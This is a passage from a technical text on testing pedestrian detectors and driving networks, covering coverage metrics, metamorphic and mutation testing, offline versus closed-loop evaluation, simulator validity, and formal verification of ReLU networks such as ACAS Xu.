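The saving grows with the number of attributes. Thirteen attributes with three values each have 1,594,323 combinations, but 15 well-chosen tests cover every pair of values.

The nine tests can miss failures that require three conditions at once. Test 4 combines low sun with a pale coat, so a detector that always fails on this pair will fail there. But a detector might fail only for adults, whose coats are seen against the bright sky, while a child's coat is seen against the dark road. None of the tests combines low sun, pale clothing and an adult. The set covers only 36 of the 108 possible triples.

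A learned function also fails in only some encounters of the same kind. If the detector misses 5% of people who wear pale coats in low sun, a single encounter will probably not show a miss. The team needs 59 such encounters for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss, or 531 for the nine tests and 4,779 for all 81 combinations. If test 4 produces misses, any of its six pairs could be responsible, and the team has to vary the attributes separately to find the cause.

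A reasonable plan would start with the pairwise set and add the triples that engineers have a physical reason to suspect will cause failures, such as the combination of low sun, a pale coat and an adult's height. Such a set doesn't help with attributes that nobody has listed.

### Coverage inside the network

Some researchers hoped to avoid the list by measuring coverage within the network. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, by analogy with the share of code that a test suite runs. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. DeepXplore's test generator altered images to make networks trained for the same task disagree, favouring changes that activated new neurons. On three networks that read handwritten digits, all 10,000 standard test images together covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons, so much seemed left to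 test.

These percentages depend heavily on the threshold. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) give a six-neuron example where coverage is 67% at a threshold of 0 and 17% at 0.75. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly full coverage. The analogy with code coverage is also weak. Tests can't expose a mistake in a line of code they never run. But a network's output depends on many neurons acting together, so a test suite can activate every neuron without ever producing the combination that makes the detector miss a person.

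Early studies reported that test suites with higher coverage revealed more faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests another explanation. Those studies generated their tests by searching for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to cause an error, and the search probably found the faults regardless of coverage.

To separate the two effects, Harel-Canada and colleagues took two standard attack algorithms and added a term that rewards spreading activity over more neurons. By varying the settings, they generated 2,095 test suites with more than 200,000 images for eight networks, two of which steered a car. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with the success of the attacks in only 2 of 64 results, and a negative correlation in 33. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural, with a negative correlation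 in 44 results. The researchers warn against making coverage the objective of test generation, though they don't call the measure useless. Because they counted successful attacks as defects, their results may not apply to failures caused by natural conditions such as low sun.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues used natural images instead. They grouped the misclassified images by features and type of error, and counted each group as one fault so that errors with the same cause counted only once. They then drew 60 random subsets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, and checked whether subsets with higher coverage contained more faults. They repeated this for six pairings of network and dataset, which gave 30 configurations for each measure.

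| Measure | What it captures | Configurations with a significant positive correlation, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Neurons active above a threshold | 2 |
| k-multisection coverage | Sections of each neuron's training range that the tests reach | 5 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | Neurons with outputs outside their training range | 2 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | Neurons with outputs above that range | 2 |
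| Top-k coverage | Neurons that are among the k most active in their layer | 4 |
| Surprise coverage, by likelihood | Range of differences from the training data, judged by how probable the neuron activity is | 3 |
| Surprise coverage, by distance | The same, judged by distance to the nearest training examples | 0 |
| Standard deviation | Spread of the image features | 10 |
| Geometric diversity | Volume that the image features span | 30 |

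The seven coverage measures had a significant positive correlation with faults in 18 of 210 configurations, where chance would produce about five. That is too little to guide testing. Geometric diversity did much better. To compute it, a separate, pre-trained image network turns each picture into a list of features, and the score rises as these lists differ more from one another. Computing it requires no access to the network under test. Its correlations with faults were moderate, mostly between 0.25 and 0.4, so a diverse suite tends to include more kinds of failure, but a team can't use the score to work out how many kinds the suite has missed.

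The one remaining argument for coverage-driven tests is that they seem to find different defects than attacks that follow the network's gradients. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) confirms that coverage-driven tests find fewer failures than those attacks. But retraining on the attacks' results doesn't repair the defects that these tests uncover.

The dispute has continued over newer measures such as NLC, proposed in 2023, which drops the threshold and uses the variance and covariance of the neurons' outputs. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that this no longer measures coverage, because adding tests can lower the score. Two tests that drive a neuron to +10 and −10 give a variance of 100, and adding tests at +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC avoids this by ignoring tests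 that lower the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests, and shuffling them changed it by up to 10.42%. The measure also has no maximum, so a team cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

### What recent studies measure instead

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have mostly kept neuron coverage and added other measures. *ADEPT* (2026), a software framework for judging test data, also offers surprise measures, coverage of a learned map of possible inputs, coverage of the network's decision boundaries, and mutation scores. *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (2026) reports how many starting images led to a failure and how many different wrong classes appeared. It also checks whether the generated images resemble the original data and keep their meaning. These figures are more informative than neuron coverage because they describe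 the failures.

Kim and colleagues recommend judging any measure by how it responds to test suites known to differ in the faults they reveal, preferably real faults that developers have made. They note that no comprehensive collection of such faults exists yet.

Other researchers study which images a team should label first instead of aiming for completeness. According to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), the network's uncertainty and its surprise at an input predict errors better than coverage does. However, uncertainty is hard to use with a pedestrian detector because a missed person usually leaves no box, and therefore no reported confidence to rank.

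*What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) measures how well such ranking finds failures. It takes images that a network classifies correctly in their clean form, selects the fifth ranked as riskiest, and counts what share of the failures this fifth contains. A random fifth would contain 20%. On two collections with mild changes, ranking by the network's confidence on the clean image captured 58% and 36%, and a score that uses perturbed copies of each image captured 67% and 45%. Even with the better score, a team that examined only the riskiest fifth would have missed 33% and 55% of the failures. Under extreme conditions, the ranking was hardly better than chance.

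Most of this evidence comes from simple images. The 2025 survey counts 64 studies that used handwritten digits and 48 that used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, but only 9 that used the Udacity driving data. Diversity plausibly also helps with street scenes, but few experiments have tested this.

### Tests that people or programs make

Recordings from real drives contain few people in low sun, so testers also create their own images and scenarios. For each one, they need the correct answer and some reason to believe that a failure on it could also happen on a road.

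Metamorphic testing can use unlabelled images because it doesn't need to know the correct output. The tester changes an image in a way that has a known effect on the right output, and a failure is a pair of outputs that breaks this relation. For example, if the tester mirrors the image, an object detector's boxes should move to the mirrored positions. DeepTest, an early tool for networks that steer cars, allowed the error on an altered image to be at most λ times the mean squared error on the original. If the tester sets λ too low, the test flags harmless variations, and if λ is too high, it misses real errors. The change must also be realistic. A slightly darker street is, but a failure on an image too dark for anyone to see the pedestrian proves nothing. The method can't detect the error when a detector misses the same person in both versions, because the two outputs still satisfy the relation.

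Differential testing compares two networks on the same image and treats disagreement as a possible failure. It suits a detector that developers have compressed to run on a car's computer, because the uncompressed version can serve as the reference. If both versions miss a person in the image, they agree, and the test does not detect the failure.

A search-based test needs a scenario with adjustable parameters and a score for how close each run came to failure. For the braking function, the parameters could be the pedestrian's speed, the starting position and the angle of the sun, and the score could be the smallest gap between car and person. A program changes the parameters, keeps the changes that shrink the gap, and reports a failure when the gap reaches zero. The 2025 survey describes FalsifyAI, which tests neural controllers by alternating between two loops. The outer loop picks starting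 points that add coverage, and the inner loop adjusts each one to bring the system closer to a violation.

Without limits on its parameters, such a search will produce collisions that no detector could prevent, such as one with a person who sprints into the road two metres ahead of the car. The failures it finds are only as credible as those limits and the simulator. As with a collection of glare images, the share of test cases that fail does not estimate how often failures happen on the road.

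Corruption tests add blur, noise or artificial fog and rain to labelled images. The label stays the same, and a failure is a person the detector found in the original image but missed in the altered one. Some of these effects are crude. A uniform grey veil dims near and distant people equally, while real fog hides distant people more. Still, in the 2026 study of perturbed images, with 18 altered copies of each picture, corruptions predicted real failures better than natural transformations did, by 7.6 and 8.3 percentage points on the two collections. A noisy image can therefore point to a fragile detection even if no camera would produce that image.

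Generative models may produce more natural test images. DeepRoad used one to add rain or snow to a recorded street scene so that testers could compare the tested function's outputs for both versions. Newer methods sample from a learned space of possible images, and some apply combinatorial testing to regions of that space. According to the survey, it is often difficult to keep the inputs generated by such methods meaningful. For example, the model may blur a pedestrian into the background, which makes the label carried over from the original image wrong.

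Even a small error rate in the generator can make most of the reported failures false. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 generated images no longer show a recognisable person, and that the detector misses 1 in 1,000 of the people who are still visible (invented figures). The test then reports failures on 100 invalid images and about 10 valid ones, so roughly nine in ten are false. The usual score for naturalness, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares whole collections of images and cannot show whether an individual image is valid. People therefore have to inspect the failures before counting them or using them for retraining.

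Mutation testing measures how well a test suite detects faults. Engineers deliberately damage the network, either by changing its training or by altering the finished model, and run the suite on each damaged version, called a mutant. The suite "kills" a mutant if the results differ enough from those of the original network. If a mutant survives, the tests would have missed that kind of damage. Kim and colleagues used 101 mutants from DeepCrime, a tool that imitates common mistakes by developers. The standard CIFAR-10 test images killed 44 of them. The same images with small adversarial changes killed 46, so the changes made the suite slightly better at exposing faults even though they altered none of the original network's answers.

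The realism of mutation testing depends on which faults are introduced. Wrong training settings are a plausible mistake, but the weaknesses that matter most for the pedestrian detector tend to come from missing data. A team could imitate these by training mutants without images of children, or without images in low sun, and checking whether they fail the test suite. If a mutant passes, a pass by the real detector is little evidence that it can handle the cases left out of that mutant's training data.

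### What a pass implies for untested inputs

Suppose the detector completes the nine pairwise tests, with 59 encounters each, and misses nobody. If the team sampled the encounters independently, it can be 95% confident, for any one test, that the miss rate is below 5% on encounters of that kind. The confidence that all nine statements are true together may be as low as 63%. The 5% limit is also 50 times the goal of one miss in 1,000, so these tests can expose a bad detector, but passing them does not show that a detector meets the goal.

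The 72 omitted triples have only indirect support. The team has to assume that a detector that handles low sun with a pale coat, and low sun with an adult, also handles all three together. Engineers can make this assumption more credible by explaining why the conditions should not interact, or they can test the triple. Workwear appears nowhere in the list, so the result gives no bound for a pedestrian wearing it. Generating another 100,000 images wouldn't change that if the generator never produced workwear.

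Even within a tested class, a finite set of images leaves some inputs untested, and only a mathematical proof can cover every input in a region. Because no specification of road traffic is complete, Grossmann and colleagues conclude that validation must play a larger role. Coverage can be sufficient for a stated list of conditions and interactions if each is encountered often enough to support its limit. Judging whether the list is long enough requires data from unscripted driving, which can be used to estimate how many kinds of situation are still missing.

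## Where in the system should behaviour be observed?

Most of the coverage and mutation tests described so far score a network on single images, but its output passes through several more steps before it affects the car's motion, which is what injures people. A tracker joins the detector's boxes from successive images into objects with a position and a speed, a planner chooses a path, and a controller operates the brakes and steering. Engineers can record data after each step and compare them with a reference. Recordings from the early steps help to locate the cause of an error, and recordings from the later steps show whether the error endangered anyone.

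| Observation point | What to record | Reference | Reveals | Hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor input | Images, exposure, time stamps | Calibration targets, a second sensor | Glare, dirt, a shifted camera, lost images | Wrong answers to good images |
| Internal activations | Outputs of the network's neurons | Activity on the training images | Unfamiliar inputs, reliance on the background | Whether the answer is right |
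| Raw detections | Boxes, classes and confidence values | Boxes drawn by people | Misses, false alarms, wrong classes | Whether an error matters to the car |
| Tracked objects | Position, speed and identity over time | Labelled tracks, lidar, satellite positioning | Late detections, lost people, wrong speeds | Whether the planner reacts correctly |
| Planned path | Intended positions and speeds for the next seconds | A human driver's path, rules for safe distances | Dangerous decisions | Errors that build up once the car follows its plans |
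| Vehicle motion | Actual position, speed and gap to people | Safety requirements | Violations of those requirements | Perception errors that happened to do no harm |

Internal activations are the hardest to judge, because nobody knows what value a given neuron should have. Engineers can check whether the activations resemble those produced by the training images, and some monitors also do this during driving. Engineers can also compute a saliency map, which marks the parts of a picture that most influenced the output. If the map highlights the zebra crossing and not the person on it, the detector may miss people who cross elsewhere. These checks help with diagnosis but don't give a failure rate.

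*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) examines tests at the point where perception passes its list of tracked objects to the planner. The list can omit a real object, include one that doesn't exist, or give an object the wrong position, speed or class. Telling these errors apart requires a rule for matching reported objects to real ones. The public driving dataset nuScenes, for example, allows a match only if the two centres lie within 2 metres of each other. A pedestrian reported 1.9 metres from the true position therefore counts as found, while one reported 2.1 metres away counts as a miss plus a false alarm, even though the car may well behave identically in both cases.

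Tracking scores can also hide when an error occurs. One common score counts a person as "mostly tracked" if the tracker follows them for more than 80% of their time in view. If the tracker loses someone in the last second of a ten-second encounter, that person still counts as mostly tracked.

Other failures do not show in the vehicle's motion. Suppose the car stops at a red light and a pedestrian whom it has not detected crosses in front of it. The car's motion is faultless, but the same missed detection could cause a collision if the light were green. Hoss and colleagues cite a US government testing framework which notes that perception outputs provide information the car's path cannot, such as the distance at which the car detected an obstacle. They also stress that safety is a property of the whole vehicle, so perception alone can at best be called reliable. Engineers therefore need recordings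 of both perception outputs and vehicle motion. It makes sense to record every observation point in every run, on a common clock, so that they can trace a near miss back to the step where it began.

### Misses that come together

Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of images, and the tracker drops a person after five misses in a row. At ten images per second, five misses take half a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres. For the same frame-level score of 90%, the probability that five given images all fail is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001, if misses are independent, but it can approach 0.1 if a single cause, such as unusual clothing, makes all images of a person fail together.

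Real detectors lie between these extremes. Let q be the probability that the detector misses a person in the next image after missing them in the current one. If the chance of a miss depends only on the result for the previous image, the probability of five misses in a row is 0.1 × q⁴.

| q | Probability of five misses in a row |
|---|---|
| 0.1 (independent) | 0.00001 |
| 0.5 | 0.006 |
| 0.9 | 0.066 |
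| 1 (one common cause) | 0.1 |

A team can estimate q from labelled sequences, but the formula fails if some people are harder to detect than others. Suppose the detector never recognises the clothing worn by 5% of pedestrians, and misses everyone else in 5.26% of images, independently from one image to the next. The overall miss rate is again 10%. The measured q is 0.53, which gives a probability of 0.008 under the formula. The true probability is 0.05, more than six times as high, because the detector misses that 5% of pedestrians in every image. Teams should therefore count long runs of misses directly for each person, and look for what those people have in common, such as the workwear in SMIRK's case.

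This count has to use the raw detections in their original order. A tracker fills short gaps by predicting where the person should be, so its output shows neither isolated misses nor how close it came to dropping the person. The prediction can also be wrong, for example if the person turns towards the road during the gap. Engineers can find that error only by comparing the tracked position with the true one.

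### Testing the network alone and in the car

Offline testing, also called model-level testing, runs the network alone on images fixed in advance, so the network's output cannot change the next image as it does in a closed-loop test. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) compares offline testing to unit testing in ordinary software, and argues that engineers cannot trace the causal chain from small prediction errors to a failure on the road.

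*Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019) measured how often the two methods disagree. The two public networks tested, Autumn and Chauffeur, compute a steering angle directly from camera images. A simulator generated 50 random scenarios with different roads and weather. A network failed the offline test if its steering angle was wrong by 2.5 degrees or more on average. In the closed-loop test, the network steered the simulated car and failed if the car strayed about a metre or more from the centre of its lane. The same group repeated the comparison with 90 scenarios and a third network, Komanda, in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021).

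| Network and number of scenarios | Passed both | Passed offline only | Passed closed loop only | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn, 50 | 4 | 22 | 0 | 24 |
| Chauffeur, 50 | 9 | 17 | 0 | 24 |
| Autumn, 90 | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur, 90 | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda, 90 | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

Offline and online tests disagreed in 34% to 63% of scenarios, and the offline result was more favourable in all but two of these cases. Ul Haq and colleagues attribute this to the accumulation of small steering errors. Each error shifts the car slightly, so the next image shows the road from a position that a well-driven car would not have reached. In one scenario the steering error stayed below 1 degree, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres off centre.

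They also looked for conditions under which the cheaper offline test would be enough. An algorithm searched the 2021 results for rules based on road type, weather and other attributes. The best rule for predicting agreement was right only 71% of the time, and the rules differed between networks.

The size of the disagreement depends partly on the set-up. These networks failed at least 80% of the closed-loop tests, so there were few cases in which an offline test could be too strict. The limit of 2.5 degrees is also based on a car travelling at 30 km/h for 2.7 seconds, which drifts about a metre. At 60 km/h the car would drift two metres, so the offline test was lenient for faster scenarios. Ul Haq and colleagues report that halving the limit changes the counts but still leaves many disagreements.

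A replication by Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They objected that the original study had averaged the steering error over a whole scenario, so long stretches of good driving could hide errors in the seconds before a failure. They also objected that it had taken the correct steering angles from an autopilot that followed a different path and therefore saw different images. They trained new versions of Autumn and Chauffeur for a small radio-controlled car on an 11-metre track and for a simulated copy of it. They corrupted the camera images with effects such as blur and fog to provoke failures. They measured the steering error only in the three seconds before the car left the track, and took the correct angle from the most similar-looking training image.

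Stocco and colleagues compared offline and closed-loop results on 18 failures and 18 failure-free cases for each of two networks, Autumn and Chauffeur. The results agreed in 94% and 100% of cases in simulation, and in 83% and 86% on the physical car. When they went back to averaging over whole scenarios in simulation, the offline test missed 11 of Autumn's 18 failures and 9 of Chauffeur's.

Large errors at the network's output thus tend to precede a failure. But engineers can choose the three-second window only after a closed-loop run has shown where the car leaves the track, and the window's images come from that run. A team with only a fixed test set has neither the location of the failure nor those images. The replication therefore shows that engineers can find the cause of a known failure in the network's output, but not that an offline test would have predicted the failure. On the physical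 car, the error also exceeded the limit in 9 of the 36 failure-free cases, sometimes because the network took a bend differently from the human driver.

In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) compared 82 versions of a driving model on 36 simulated urban routes averaging 1.5 km. Their driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and other infractions. Two error measures from earlier research had correlations of 0.22 and 0.56 with this score, and the best existing measure reached 0.61. One difficulty is that an offline error measure treats all deviations of the same size from the human driver's action alike. Moving into the left lane and moving into the right lane may count as equally large errors, even if only one of those lanes contains another car.

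One proposed measure gives more weight to errors on images where the model is uncertain. It estimates uncertainty by running the model several times with randomly chosen neurons switched off and recording how much the outputs vary. This weighting raised the correlation with driving scores to 0.69, or to 0.80 when several separately trained models were used to estimate uncertainty instead. A correlation of 0.69 accounts for less than half of the variation in driving scores. On longer routes with a small physical vehicle, the unweighted error tracked the driving score better than the weighted error did.

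NAVSIM falls between the two types of test. It starts from a real recording and simulates the planned path a few seconds ahead to check for collisions and progress, but other road users don't react to the car. Aich and colleagues found that NAVSIM's score predicted driving performance in their simulator, where traffic does react, less well than their own measure did. Because NAVSIM simulates only a few seconds, it also misses errors that build up slowly.

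These experiments support using offline tests to reject bad versions early and to compare new versions on identical images, but not skipping the closed-loop test for a version that passes. Most of the networks produced steering or a path, so the percentages do not apply to a pedestrian detector, whose errors pass through a tracker and a planner before they affect the vehicle.

### Weighting an error by its effect on the plan

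Planning-aware metrics distinguish between missing a person in front of the car and missing a person behind a fence, which a simple miss count treats as equal. The simplest such metric assigns each position around the car a probability that an error there is critical, with high values directly ahead. It needs no planner, but it considers only position, so it treats a person walking away from the road the same as one running into it.

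*Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) describes a more detailed metric, which runs a planner twice, first on the true objects and then on the detected ones. The planner is a neural network trained to imitate human drivers, and in each run it assigns probabilities to the car's possible next positions. The score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is zero if they are identical and grows as they differ more.

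In a simplified case with two options, the planner, given the true objects, assigns braking a probability of 0.9 and driving on 0.1. If the detector misses the pedestrian ahead, the values become 0.1 and 0.9, and the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) = 1.76. If it misses someone on a distant pavement, the probability of braking might fall from 0.05 to 0.04, for a divergence of about 0.001. Philion and colleagues showed people scenes in which this metric and standard ones ranked the severity of errors differently, and people's judgements matched the planning-aware metric 79% of the time.

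The divergence measures a change in behaviour, which need not be harmful. A false alarm that makes the car slow down on an empty road can score as badly as a missed pedestrian. Hoss and colleagues describe metrics that measure danger more directly. One applies formal rules for safe distances to the true and the detected scene. If the true scene is dangerous and the detected one is not, the error is a safety-critical miss, and the reverse is a safety-critical ghost. This metric treats a person missing from the list and a person listed in the wrong place alike, which avoids the problem with the 2-metre limit. Another metric, incurred severity, is the worst harm that could follow from acting on the detected scene minus the worst that could follow from acting on the true one. Mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist then counts only if the planner is less cautious around cyclists.

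The distance rules can also account for uncertainty. If the perception system estimates with 95% confidence that a pedestrian is between 29 and 31 metres away, an action passes only if it is safe at every distance in that range. As of 2021, Hoss and colleagues knew of no demonstration of safety-critical misses and ghosts on real data.

Planning-aware metrics do not always predict driving better than simple ones. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, built 16 object detectors into a complete simulated driving system and compared their offline scores with how well the car drove. The nuScenes Detection Score, which combines misses with errors in position, speed and class, correlated better with driving performance than average precision did. The researchers advise against relying on planner-centric metrics alone. If a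 planner ignores pedestrians, a metric based on it would not penalise a detector for missing them. The results also no longer apply once the planner changes. Engineers can best use such a metric to decide which errors to examine first, alongside a count of missed people that doesn't depend on any planner.

### When an observation in simulation counts

Closed-loop tests mostly take place in simulators, so their results depend on how closely the simulator matches reality. Wood and colleagues consider a simulator accurate enough if removing its simplifications would not change the test's outcome. They propose comparing each simulation with a more realistic one, and the most realistic with real driving. Since nobody can do this for every rare case, they would repeat only some of the difficult scenarios with the real car and separately check the models of individual parts, such as the sensors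 and the vehicle's dynamics.

When simulated images are checked against real ones, a small average difference in error can hide large differences in individual cases. Ul Haq and colleagues matched 92 simulated sequences with real ones that had similar steering angles. The average difference in steering error was below their 2.5-degree limit for both networks, Autumn and Chauffeur, but 31.5% of the pairs exceeded the limit for Chauffeur. Stocco and colleagues pointed out that the matched images often looked different, and used a generative network to translate real images into simulated ones. For networks trained on real images, the difference in errors was negligible in 55% of sequences for Autumn and 77% for Chauffeur. They also cited an earlier comparison of virtual and physical tests that found 60% transferability.

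Another check is to run the same tests in a second simulator. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) reports a study that moved a pedestrian detection system, and the search program that tests it, from one industrial simulator to another. A failure that occurs in only one simulator may be caused by that simulator, though two simulators can also share a mistake.

Wood and colleagues want the final statement about safety to include the remaining doubt about the simulator, but give no formula. A simple bound is available. Whenever the real car would fail, either the simulated car fails too or the simulator is wrong about that encounter, so

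real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + rate at which the simulator wrongly reports a pass.

Suppose the car passes 3,000 simulated encounters, which limits the simulated failure rate to 0.1% with 95% confidence. The team repeats 300 of them, chosen at random, with a real car and a dummy, and finds no case where the simulator wrongly reported a pass. This limits the rate of wrong passes to 1%, also with 95% confidence. The real failure rate is then at most 1.1%, with at least 90% confidence. A million more simulated encounters would hardly lower this limit. To limit the rate of wrong passes to 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 real repeats, which would be enough to limit the real failure rate to 0.1% without a simulator.

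Passing a simulated test is therefore weak evidence that the complete car has a very low failure rate, unless engineers can show in some other way that the simulator is accurate. Engineers can use a simulated failure sooner, because a single real test can confirm it.

Simulation is also more credible at some observation points than at others. The planner receives a list of objects, which engineers can simulate without modelling light or lenses, so Wood and colleagues would test it mainly in simulation. They validate perception mainly on real recordings, because artificial images are not realistic enough. Engineers can then use the error statistics from these recordings to build a model that removes or shifts objects in the planner's simulated input. This model has to reproduce runs of misses as well as their average rate. If it drops each pedestrian independently in 10% of images, five misses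 in a row will almost never occur in simulation, even if one real pedestrian in twenty causes them.

### One network from camera to path

An end-to-end model does not separate perception from planning. Its single network may produce no list of objects, so there is no miss rate to compare with a goal such as one in 1,000 encounters. Engineers also cannot test planning on its own by supplying an invented list, so every test requires realistic sensor data, which simulators are worst at producing. If the car fails to brake for a person, the recording does not show whether the network overlooked them or expected them to wait.

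Developers have accepted these losses because the models drive well. Aich and colleagues note that learned models have overtaken modular ones on the public leaderboard of the simulator CARLA. They also report that by 2025 camera-based planners generally produced waypoints (the positions the car should pass through over the next few seconds), which a conventional controller could turn into steering and braking. This restores one observation point, because engineers can compare the waypoints with the road layout and with the positions of people in labelled recordings. They can also test the controller separately.

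To make more of the processing chain observable, developers can train the same network to also report objects, lanes and predicted movements. How much this helps depends on how the network uses these outputs to plan the path. If it computes the object list on a side branch that the planner doesn't use, it can report a pedestrian correctly and still plan a path through them. If the path depends only on the reported objects, testers can trace a dangerous path to a missing pedestrian, but the planner loses any detail the list leaves out, such as where a person is looking. Many designs pass both the objects and other internal features to the planner.

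Engineers can test whether the planned path depends on the object list by deleting a pedestrian from the list, leaving the image unchanged, and checking whether the path changes. If the path still includes a stop, it relies on information that bypasses the list, and a low miss rate in the list is poor evidence that the car will brake. Adding a pedestrian to the list who is not in the image shows whether a correct detection would be enough to make the car stop.

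## What can be proved about a neural network?

Formal verification, unlike a test, can cover every input in a region, including inputs that nobody will ever generate. Ashmore and colleagues place it alongside testing during development, as a second source of evidence before engineers build the network into a system.

A verifier is a program that takes a trained network f, an input region X and a property P. Its task is to prove that f(x) satisfies P for every x in X, or to find a counterexample, an x in X for which f(x) violates P. If it does neither in the time allowed, it reports "unknown".

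The best-known property is local robustness. A classifier is locally robust at an image c if it gives the same class to c and to every image x that differs from c by at most ε, written ‖x − c‖ ≤ ε. The distance is often the largest change to any single colour value. With ε = 1/255, each value can rise or fall by at most one step on the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary image file. A colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, so up to 3^3072 different image files, a number with 1,466 digits, lie within this distance of c. That is too many to test one by one, but a single proof covers them all. For the pedestrian detector, the corresponding property is that it still reports the person in c with enough confidence for every such x.

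### A small proof

Many of the networks in this research use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Consider a tiny network with two inputs a and b, each between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a).

Suppose the property to prove is y ≤ 1.5. Interval arithmetic computes the range of each operation's output from the ranges of its inputs. Both a − b and b − a lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, and y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the calculation treats the two ReLU terms as independent. They can't both be 1, since the first reaches 1 only if a = 1 and b = 0, and the second only if a = 0 and b = 1.

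Splitting the region into two cases proves the property. If a ≥ b, the second term is zero and y = a − b, which is at most 1. If a < b, the first term is zero and y = b − a, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input in the region, so y ≤ 1 for all of them.

Better bounds can also prove it without a split. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Putting this line in place of both ReLUs gives

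y ≤ (a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel because the bounds are formulas in a and b, not just numbers. Interval arithmetic and this linear method are both forms of bound propagation, which computes bounds layer by layer from the input to the output. This computation is fast and runs well on graphics processors.

Linear bounds are also sometimes too loose. Suppose the property is that the two ReLUs never both exceed 0.2. At a = b the linear upper bound on each is 0.5, so the bounds can't rule out a violation. Splitting on the sign of a − b rules it out, because one ReLU is then zero in each case. Branch and bound automates such splits. If the computed bounds are too loose, the verifier picks a ReLU whose input could have either sign and treats the two signs as separate problems. It continues until it has proved every branch or found a counterexample. The best tools in 2026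 combine linear bound propagation with branch and bound, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

### Exact solvers and their cost

An exact solver treats the whole question as one set of constraints. In the mixed-integer version, each ReLU gets an extra variable δ that must be 0 or 1. For t = ReLU(z) with z between −1 and 1, the constraints are t ≥ 0, t ≥ z, t ≤ δ and t ≤ z + 1 − δ. With δ = 1 they force t = z, and with δ = 0 they force t = 0. The solver then searches for values that satisfy all these constraints and y > 1.5. No such values exist in the example, which proves the property.

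Satisfiability solvers represent the two cases of each ReLU as logical alternatives. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, to networks with ReLUs. The algorithm temporarily lets a candidate solution violate some ReLUs, repairs the violations one by one, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only occasionally.

The main difficulty is the number of cases. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2^300 (about 2 × 10^90) combinations of active and inactive units. Bounds on each ReLU's input eliminate many of them. For example, if a ReLU's input is a − b, where a lies between 0.6 and 1 and b between 0 and 0.5, the input is always positive, so there is no need to consider the inactive case. A small input region is usually easier to verify than a large one because more ReLUs stay active or inactive throughout it.

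Katz and colleagues state that the exact problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known shortcut makes it fast in every case. One of the competition's benchmarks illustrates this by turning logic formulas into networks. The logical variables p, q and r become inputs that should be 0 or 1. The clause "p or q or not r" becomes ReLU(r − p − q), which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Further ReLUs detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. A verifier that quickly decided every such network would also quickly decide whether any formula of this kind can be true, and no known method does that in time polynomial in the formula's length.

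*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines the two qualities by which researchers classify verifiers. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if it proves every true property. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete, as the example showed. Exact solvers and branch and bound can be both, given unlimited time. A random search that reports "proved" whenever it finds no counterexample accepts every true property but also some false ones, so it is complete but unsound. Soundness matters more for safety evidence, since an incomplete verifier only leaves some true properties unproved.

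### ACAS Xu and the 2026 competition

The classic case is ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Its early prototype had 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. Five inputs describe the aircraft and a nearby intruder, including their speeds and courses. Five outputs score the possible advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and several turns. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that a network always advises "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away, and never does so if the intruder is close and on a collision course. Earlier dedicated tools had verified only very small networks, such as those with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

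ACAS Xu suits formal proof because its inputs are physical quantities, so engineers can write down both the input region and the rule. In the original work, verification took between seconds and days, and some cases never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 combinations of network and property within a limit of 116 seconds each. The property held in 139, and the tools found counterexamples in the other 47.

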